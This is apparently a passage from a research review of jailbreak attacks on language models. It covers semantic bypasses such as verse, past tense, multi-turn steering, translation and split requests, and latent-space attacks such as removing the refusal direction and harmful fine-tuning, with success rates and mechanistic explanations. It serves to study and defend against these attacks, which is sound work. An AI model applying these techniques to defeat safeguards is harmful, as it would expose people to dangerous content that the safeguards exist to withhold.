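An attacker can also make the harmful content a by-product of another task, such as completing a program or filling gaps in a technical document. The user then seems to want working code or a finished text, and the request doesn't look like a question or an instruction about something harmful. A model that judges requests by their form will therefore treat it as routine.

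Xu and colleagues attribute the success of their strongest attack to this kind of diversion, and the coding attack in their benchmark relies on it too. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each attempt at the coding attack used about 890 tokens, compared with about 82,000 for conversational steering. But a heavy disguise can spoil the answer for the attacker, as it did in the tests on Claude Opus 4.

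### Verse, genre and tense

A change of genre alters only the style of a request, for example by turning it into a poem or a folktale, and keeps the speaker and stated purpose the same. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) compared verse and prose versions of requests with the same intent, on models from several providers, to isolate the effect of style. According to a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), verse succeeded up to 18 times as often as prose, and later work on folktales found slightly higher rates still.

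The figure of 18 is a maximum, and a ratio can be large when the starting rate is small. Rises from 1% to 18% and from 5% to 90% would both give a ratio of 18.

The follow-up also tested sound, vocabulary, grammar, structure and meaning separately to find out which features of a poem matter. No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Attacks succeeded when unusual style and substituted words accumulated. This makes a targeted fix difficult, because training a model to guard against rhyme or metaphor would leave other combinations untouched.

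An even smaller change, to the past tense, turns a request for instructions into a question about how people once did something, which resembles ordinary historical curiosity. Both kinds of change exploit the assumption that a model which has learned to refuse a request in one style will refuse it in every other. If the model has partly learned to react to typical phrasing, as the work on refusal triggers suggests, an unusual style removes some of the cues for refusal.

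### Steering over several turns

In a steering attack, the user begins with an innocent topic and moves towards the goal in small steps, often by asking the model to expand on its previous answer. No single message has to state the whole request. Xu and colleagues point out that most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges, which means that long conversations differ from anything the model has learned to refuse. The commitment condition in the Wharton experiment used the same approach in two steps and had the largest effect of the seven conditions.

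People were good at rewording requests to get past a model's safeguards before automated methods arrived. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues in which human-written conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests.

More recent models resist single-turn attacks well but are more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco measured a success rate of 2.19% for single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.16% for multi-turn attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Settings also matter, as switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by about 45 percentage points.

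Steering may not fully explain the higher rates, because a conversation also gives the attacker more tries. If each try were independent, five tries at a 2.19% success rate would produce at least one success 10.5% of the time, and ten tries at 2.74% would do so 24% of the time. These figures are close to Cisco's multi-turn rates. Repetition could therefore explain much of the difference, but the calculation does not show that it does, because real tries are not independent.

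A very small experiment provides similar evidence. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations with each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, but three of those succeeded with the first message, before the attacker could steer the conversation. Only the fourth, with GPT-5.2, succeeded through a change of approach after a refusal.

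*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns and whether success means one harmful response or a completed harmful task. This distinction matters especially for steering because a conversation can produce one alarming paragraph long before it produces anything useful.

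Developers have started to measure harm that builds up across a conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests from adversarial human testers, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the context rather than an explicit request.

### Translation, ciphers and split requests

Translating a request into a rarely used language is a semantic bypass because only the wording changes, while the goal stays the same and the text remains fluent. Unlike the other families, it adds no story, excuse or disguise, and a speaker of the language would recognise the request at once. It defeats the assumption that refusal learned mostly in widely used languages will carry over to the rest. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 68.5% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2% on o1-mini. The higher figure may include replies that only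 translated the request back.

A cipher also preserves the goal, but the result is not fluent language and must be decoded before anyone can read it. A cipher is therefore a form of obfuscation and falls outside the definition. Not all published classifications make this distinction. Zhou and colleagues label the language of the translation attack natural and that of the cipher attack perturbed, which is consistent with the definition here. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism, so they put both in one category, for attacks that exploit specific flaws in a model.

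The difference matters in practice because developers seem to have largely protected their newer models against simple ciphers. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite that scores robustness from 0 to 100, gave Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 between 96 and 99.9 for resisting ciphers. The older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 scored between 61 and 74.

An attacker can split a request by cutting its words into fragments, but the text is then no longer fluent, and the attack is obfuscation, like a cipher. If the attacker instead divides the request into readable parts and has the model put them together, the attack is a semantic bypass, because the whole goal is still present in the conversation. The benchmark's version of this semantic bypass succeeded 2.5% of the time on both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reached 20% and 24% on the new goals.

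The hardest case is an attacker who splits a harmful request into innocent parts, sends them to separate sessions, and combines the answers without the model's help. Cisco Talos found malicious users doing this successfully. No single input contains the harmful goal and no single response fulfils it, so none of the sessions contains a jailbreak under the formal definition. Each answer may be exactly what the developer would want the model to give. This is still misuse, but the model cannot recognise the harm from any one conversation, so better refusal within a session cannot prevent it. Only a defender who can connect the sessions has a chance of noticing.

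### Searches and combinations on 2026 models

Attackers can also let a program search for a wording that works. When Franco used TAP, it succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was lower largely because it returned a non-empty response only 56% of the time across the TAP and persuasion attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Most successes came in the first one or two rounds of rewriting, so a long search added little.

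Resistance to this kind of search varies much more between companies than resistance to ciphers does. On the PAIR test in *aiXamine*, Claude 4.5 scored 96 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99, so a model that anyone can download is not necessarily easy to jailbreak with text.

Attackers can also combine families of techniques. Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. These included role-play, false authority, document completion, encodings and translation. In July 2026 they tested leading commercial models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and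 nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The researchers estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did far better than chance but mostly exploited the same weaknesses, since the expert's combinations worked best on each model in the same areas as the random ones. The counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that people identified and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

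The zeros for Fable 5 are compatible with Franco's successes on the same model. Timm and colleagues used prompts that did not adapt to the target, and looked for one strategy that would work on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, where developers concentrate their safeguards. Franco allowed a separate rewrite for each request and covered ten kinds of harm, including misinformation, on which Fable 5 did worst.

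## Refusal inside the model, and attacks that act on it

Whether a model refuses a reworded request depends on the activations it computes from the text. The difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests is simple enough to measure and alter.

### Concepts as directions

An activation contains thousands of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across all these numbers, while a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. If a model has a direction for positive sentiment, for example, activations for cheerful reviews lie further along it than activations for angry ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models represent many concepts this way, including truthfulness and fairness. Moving an activation along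 such a direction, which researchers call steering, can strengthen or weaken the concept's effect on the output.

The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones:

*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation for a request *x* at one chosen layer and token position, usually at or near the end of the input. The first sum runs over a set *H* of harmful requests and the second over a set *B* of harmless ones, and |*H*| and |*B*| are the sizes of these sets. Any two requests differ in many ways, such as topic and length, but averaging over many requests cancels out most of these differences and leaves what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

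Harmful requests may have more in common than being refused, since they also share harmful subject matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but sorts requests by whether the model refused them. The two versions can give different directions if a model answers some harmful requests or refuses some harmless ones.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model's activations contain only two numbers. Its mean activation is (8, 9) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (8 − 2, 9 − 1) = (6, 8). Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation (*a*, *b*), meaning how far it lies along the direction, is 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*.

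| Input | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (8, 9) | 12 |
| Average harmless request | (2, 1) | 2 |
| A plain harmful request | (9, 8) | 11.8 |
| The same request, rephrased | (3, 2) | 3.4 |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection is above 7, halfway between the two averages. It will refuse the plain request and answer the rephrased one, although both are requests for the same thing. An attacker who could change the activations could get an answer without rephrasing, by lowering the plain request's projection from 11.8 to below 7. Conversely, raising the projection of an average harmless request from 2 to 12 would make the model refuse it.

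Real models have no known threshold of this kind, because their later layers continue to process the activation. Rephrasing a real request may also move its activation less, or in a different direction.

### Strengthening and removing the direction

The direction, being a difference between two averages, might only reflect that harmful requests are about different things, and have no influence on the reply. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

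In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 popular open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, which is evidence that refusal depends on it. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, which shows that it is sufficient to cause refusal.

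Removing the direction had little effect on most measures of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. When Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the removal, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7. They then searched for directions that would control refusal with fewer side effects, and these reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average. Some of the damage therefore came from other information mixed into the averaged direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

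### Whether one direction is enough

Wollschläger and colleagues also found many more directions that control refusal than the original work had suggested. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions in which every weighted sum with no negative weights would also control refusal. These sums form a cone in activation space. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimensions increased, especially in smaller models.

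Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix what earlier layers kept apart. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that passed, though each additional one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together suppressed refusal more than removing one did, which suggests that they are not all versions of a single mechanism. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

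Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, approached the dispute by computing a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as declining to assist with crime, declining to give professional advice, and pointing out that a question is incomplete. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Gemma 2 9B, two of the directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were far from identical but much more similar than chance would explain. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared directions in two other models and found no similarity with a random direction above 0.045 in absolute value.

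Despite these differences, strengthening almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both on requests that the model should refuse and on harmless ones. Refusal rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had almost no effect in Qwen 7B, where refusal rates were 50% and 47%, compared with 50% before the change. The style of the refusals did vary. Some directions produced moral objections, others terse expressions of confusion, and others reminders that the model is not human.

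Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating it as human. Removing a single direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal worked much more broadly, stopping 70% to 87% of refusals in a mixed test on three models. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a topic or style.

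Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably by adding directions until more made no difference. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Different ways of computing it gave different directions that worked about equally well.

They got a very different result when they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even removing five directions barely reduced these refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, and it made the output incoherent in Qwen2.5 3B. Removing the safety direction also did little to stop them. The evidence is limited to these two small models and 50 prompts in each test.

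These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. One direction is usually enough to control safety refusals in the models tested, but other directions work too, and none of them accounts for every reason a model may decline. An attacker needs only one direction that works, so a defence that protects a single direction leaves the model open to attacks on the others.

Refusal can also fail without a direct change along the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examined a direction associated with a compliant persona, which suppresses refusal when strengthened. If it worked by cancelling the refusal direction, the cosine similarity between the two would be close to −1. It was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, closer to perpendicular than to opposite, so the persona must affect refusal mainly by a less direct route.

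Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal at a slightly later position. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, so detectors could look for that representation.

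### How training shapes the direction

None of this explains why refusals of such varied requests depend so heavily on one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this dependence to repetition in the training examples. Many refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and training on each example makes its first word more likely in that context.

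The argument starts from the effect of one training example on the activation at the last layer. The adjustment that would most directly make the right first word more likely is proportional to

*w* − *w̄*

where *w* is the model's internal vector for the refusal's first word and *w̄* is the average of its vectors for all possible words, weighted by how likely the model currently thinks each one is. If every refusal starts with the same word, *w* is the same in every example. Unless *w̄* varies a great deal, examples about explosives, fraud and hate speech all push the activations in much the same direction.

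Labunets measures how widely a set of vectors spreads with a quantity called stable rank. It is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and it rises as they spread more evenly over several directions. For the first words of the training refusals, the stable rank is

1 / *f*

where *f* is the share of refusals that start with the most common first word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I". If three quarters of them do, it is only 1.33, while eight equally common first words would give 8. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Labunets compared the activations for individual harmful requests with the harmless average. The stable rank of these differences was only about 1 to 3 for sets of 60 requests.

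To test whether more varied openings would help, Labunets trained versions of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The versions differed in how many different first words their refusals used, from 1 to 16. Labunets compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the time, so that their refusal rates would be similar. The more varied the openings, the more widely the activations spread, and the less refusal fell when Labunets removed a single direction.

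The experiment used one model with a billion parameters and did not test an attacker who removes several directions at once. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. Still, the result suggests that the refusal direction comes partly from how developers write refusals. Stock phrases in refusals may make it easier to stop a model from refusing, and Kim and Kim also linked them to excessive refusal.

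Labunets also tested when in training the direction begins to affect refusal. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the test requests, and removing the direction made it refuse less often, especially in the later versions. The direction may arise differently in other models. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused a substantial share of requests, so post-training may have strengthened something already there in those models.

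### Where latent-space attacks act

Latent-space attacks can target more than the refusal direction. They differ in where they act, how long the changes they make last and what access the attacker needs.

| Where the attack acts | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | The numbers that represent the input tokens | One run | Ability to give the model numbers instead of text |
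| Activations during a run | The numbers that pass between layers | One run | Ability to alter the computation as it happens |
| Weights | The model's parameters | Permanent in that copy | The parameters, or a service that fine-tunes them |

An input embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token. The vocabulary is finite, so text can produce only a limited set of embeddings. An attacker who supplies the numbers directly can also use values in between, which correspond to no text. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) showed that such attacks can remove refusals in four open models.

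Attacks on activations happen later, while the model processes the input. An attacker can remove the refusal direction, or search for a harmful change without knowing what concept it affects. Either change disappears when the attacker stops applying it.

Attacks on weights include harmful fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights, and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the refusal direction. These are latent-space attacks only in the broad sense. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" for changes to either activations or weights. The difference between the two matters in practice because one person can alter the weights once and share the modified model with people who have no technical skill. All these attacks affect only the model the attacker tampers with, whereas a text prompt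 can also work on other models.

An attacker usually needs white-box access to find text optimised against a model's internal signals, such as an adversarial suffix, but not to use it. Arditi and colleagues found in one small model that an adversarial suffix worked by suppressing the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues then found suffixes that suppressed one of their other refusal directions, and these succeeded about as often as removing that direction from the activations. Text input alone can therefore suppress these directions, at least in the small models studied so far. Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that such text can also evade a detector that reads activations.

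### Why open-weight models are most exposed

An attacker with black-box access normally cannot alter a model's embeddings, activations or weights. The main exception is when a company offers fine-tuning of its closed models as a service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. The company can screen the training data and the resulting model, although Hossain, Kowal and colleagues point to work in which attackers disguised harmful data to pass such checks. An attacker could also steal a closed model's weights or get them from an insider.

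An attacker can tamper with an open-weight model directly, without using a provider's service or stealing the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. They applied nine kinds of tampering, two of which imitated developers who accidentally weaken a model by fine-tuning it on harmless data. They tuned each attack to each model and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT method.

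When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value. Even within this limit, the most effective attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For the models of seven or eight billion parameters without added defences, that score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

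The attacks caused only part of this. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after the most effective attack, so it had few safeguards to begin with. Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test of one kind of harmful fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families.

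Changes to the weights were a greater threat than an attack on input embeddings. The different forms of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models, while the embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability.

Refusal training in an open-weight model therefore protects mainly against people who use the model as released. Anyone willing to alter the model has little need for a semantic jailbreak. The harm this allows depends on what the model can do. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so people can tamper with increasingly capable models.

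### Using the same interventions to test models

Developers of closed models also have reason to try these attacks on their own systems. Testers cannot try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find may not be the worst possible. Che and colleagues compare the problem with designing buildings, which engineers make strong enough to bear several times the expected load. If a model withstands direct changes to its activations or weights, testers can be more confident that it will withstand prompts nobody has tried.

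To check whether this reasoning holds, they used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, producing 65 versions with different degrees of removal. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six that altered activations or weights. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed another text attack that the other researchers could not see in advance. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the versions.

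Versions that were more vulnerable to attacks on embeddings and activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the five text attacks, although this relationship was weaker for the institute's attack. Adding tampering results to those from some text attacks also improved predictions of how badly a version would do against the most successful text attack. When the predictions used four results, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

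The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks than for forgotten knowledge. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than the text attacks. But nine models were too few to show whether vulnerability to tampering reliably predicts vulnerability to text attacks. All nine also derived from Llama 3 8B, so other models may behave differently.

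Some developers go further and alter activations during training, so that the model learns to refuse even when something disturbs its internal representations.

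## What the two kinds of attack have in common

Semantic bypasses change text and latent-space attacks change activations, but both may succeed for the same reason, by separating what the model understands about a request from whether it refuses. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.
2. Successful semantic bypasses weaken the refusal signal.
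3. Latent-space attacks weaken the same signal directly.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. An attack could weaken refusal by making the request look harmless to the model, in which case the model's understanding and behaviour would still agree. The argument also needs evidence that the model recognises the harm when it complies. "Recognises" here means only that the activations for the request resemble those for other harmful requests more than those for harmless ones.

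### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Chat models put each user message into a template, so a few fixed tokens come between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens. This suggested that refusal forms at these tokens, after the model has read the request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

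To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests, so the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

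Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues instead asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, strengthening the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, strengthening it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

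A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by promoting the words a model has learned to refuse with. This fits Labunets's finding that repeated opening phrases in the refusals used for training help create the direction. The objection casts doubt on whether the direction represents a decision to refuse, but not on whether refusal and harmfulness are separate signals.

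The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate directions in five model families, but in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and clearly distinct only in later layers, about 20 to 28. Harmfulness may not be a single signal either. In Olmo 3 7B, *harmfulness directions in olmo* found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. It also found that a direction can reflect wording instead of meaning.

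Detectors also help test whether models represent harm in inputs that they fail to refuse. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* describes a detector that reads models' internal states and missed half as many harmful inputs as the models' own refusals did. The activations therefore contain information about harm that the models' behaviour does not reflect, although the models may not use this information themselves.

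### What semantic bypasses do to refusal

Role-play is the clearest support for the argument. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into four role-play settings. The models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and test set, but only 0% to 10% on average across the four settings.

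The researchers then measured how well the activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Let *r* be the average difference between the two groups without role-play, and *d* the average difference with it. The share of the original signal that remains is

(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. The score is 1 if role-play leaves the difference unchanged, 0.5 if it halves it, and 0 if nothing remains along the original direction.

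In three models, when role-play stopped the model from refusing a request, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. The models kept most of the distinction while reading the request but lost most of it before replying. When the models still refused, the score before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30, so role-play weakened the signal in those cases too, but less.

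The harmless requests were in the same role-play settings, so the score does not simply detect role-play. The Llama and Qwen models received a short standard instruction with the plain requests but not with the role-play, which is a flaw. Gemma received no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern.

Xu and colleagues compared activations across a wider range of attacks. In an early layer, each attack formed its own cluster, but in a deep layer, jailbreaks of every type lay in a region separate from a tight cluster of harmless prompts. Attacks that look different as text may therefore lead to similar internal states. But jailbreaks also tend to be longer and stranger than ordinary questions, so the clusters alone cannot show whether the deep layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones or disguised requests from plain ones.

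In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how seven attacks affect individual components of five older open models. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, and identified the attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that contributed most to words of refusal or agreement. In Llama 2 7B, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction reduced the refusal head's activity to 10% of its level on plain harmful requests, and raised the agreement head's activity to its normal level for safe requests. Jailbreaks that the probes scored as safer also tended to shift the heads further, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models.

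He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal components, but in 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, the refusal head stayed within 2% of its normal activity on harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, the automated rewriting attack PAIR left the refusal head's activity almost exactly at 1 but raised the agreement head's to 0.98. In such cases the attack seems to have outweighed the refusal signal without weakening it.

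In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) also describe refusal as outweighed. They examined nine attacks on five open models. Their "toxic concept" is the main direction in which harmful or jailbreak prompts differ from harmless ones, and their "jailbreak concept" is the main direction in which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful requests. They looked up the words that each direction most promoted. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the toxic concept for several attacks promoted words like "caution" and "warning", as it did for plain harmful requests. The jailbreak concept often promoted "sure" or "yes".

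They conclude that the model detects the harm but a second signal overrides it. But for translated and encoded requests, the words obtained from the jailbreak concept included "translate" and "decode", which suggests that the concept may simply represent the form of the attack rather than a willingness to comply.

Chua and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the premise that successful bypasses weaken refusal. They measured both signals just before the reply for three kinds of successful attack:

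| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only persona framing matches the argument. With PAIR, the refusal signal was active, but the model answered anyway. A study by Ball and colleagues, cited in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), also found that successful jailbreaks weakened the model's recognition that prompts were harmful.

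The studies disagree about PAIR. He and colleagues found that models still represented its prompts as harmful in their final layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that they activated the same warning words as plain harmful requests. PAIR has no fixed style, so two sets of its prompts can contain different attacks. The disagreement may also come from the choice of models and layers.

### What latent-space attacks do to refusal

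An attack that removes the refusal direction weakens refusal almost by definition. The claim that semantic bypasses weaken the same signal needs evidence. Arditi and colleagues provide some, because the adversarial suffix they studied suppressed the same direction through text alone.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the link in both directions for role-play, which weakens a signal in the models' activations. When they removed this signal from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. When they restored it in role-play prompts, the models refused again, with refusal rates reaching 100% at some settings. Changing the activations directly can therefore imitate or reverse the effect of the text.

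These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the direction on the same requests they used to find it. They later used separate requests to test related changes, which reversed the effect of individual parts of the role-play. These changes often restored refusal too, but one also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the signal is not specific to harm.

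Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal judgement of harmfulness largely survived fine-tuning that taught it to accept harmful requests. It is less clear whether this judgement survives when an attacker removes the refusal direction. Where the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned, as around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction also removes much of the harmfulness direction.

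Other latent-space attacks may not target refusal. Strengthening a compliant persona suppresses refusal less directly, and an attack on input embeddings searches for any change that makes the model comply. The premise is well supported for attacks aimed at the refusal direction, but researchers have not shown that it covers every attack on activations.

### Rival explanations

The shared-mechanism argument describes what happens inside a model during an attack. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why training leaves models open to such attacks. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attack creates a situation in which the first two goals override the third. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's general training covers more kinds of text than its safety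 training, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so an attack that gets past those tokens succeeds. A fourth explanation is that models represent context badly. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the model's attention moves away from the harmful request as an attack proceeds.

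These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Does the model still represent the harm? | Where does refusal fail? | What should help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Yes | Wherever the pull to comply is stronger | Giving refusal priority |
| Mismatched generalisation | Often not | Before the reply | Safety training on more kinds of text |
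| Shallow safety training | Yes | In the first few tokens of the reply | Training refusal to persist later in a reply |
| Poor representation of context | Less as other text intervenes | Between the request and the reply | Keeping the request influential |

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested the shallow-training explanation with an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. These words come after the request, so they cannot change how the model has represented it. The attack reduced refusal from 100% to 3% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kwon then added the harmfulness direction back at different points in the reply. Adding it throughout the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it everywhere. Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to the first token alone restored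 9%. Refusal therefore fails early in the reply, as Qi and colleagues proposed, but over several tokens.

In a further test that suggests why, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the supplied words. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The attack therefore relies largely on a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. The competing objectives explanation predicts this, because pretraining teaches models to continue text.

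Shallow training explains role-play less well, because the signal Chowdhury and colleagues measured had already faded before the reply began. It also does not easily explain the replies, observed by He and colleagues, that open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. If the opening determined the rest of the reply, those replies should have remained refusals. However, Chua and colleagues found that under persona framing and PAIR, signals of harm and refusal returned during the reply, but too late to stop it. If safety training had covered more of the reply, the model might have stopped at that point.

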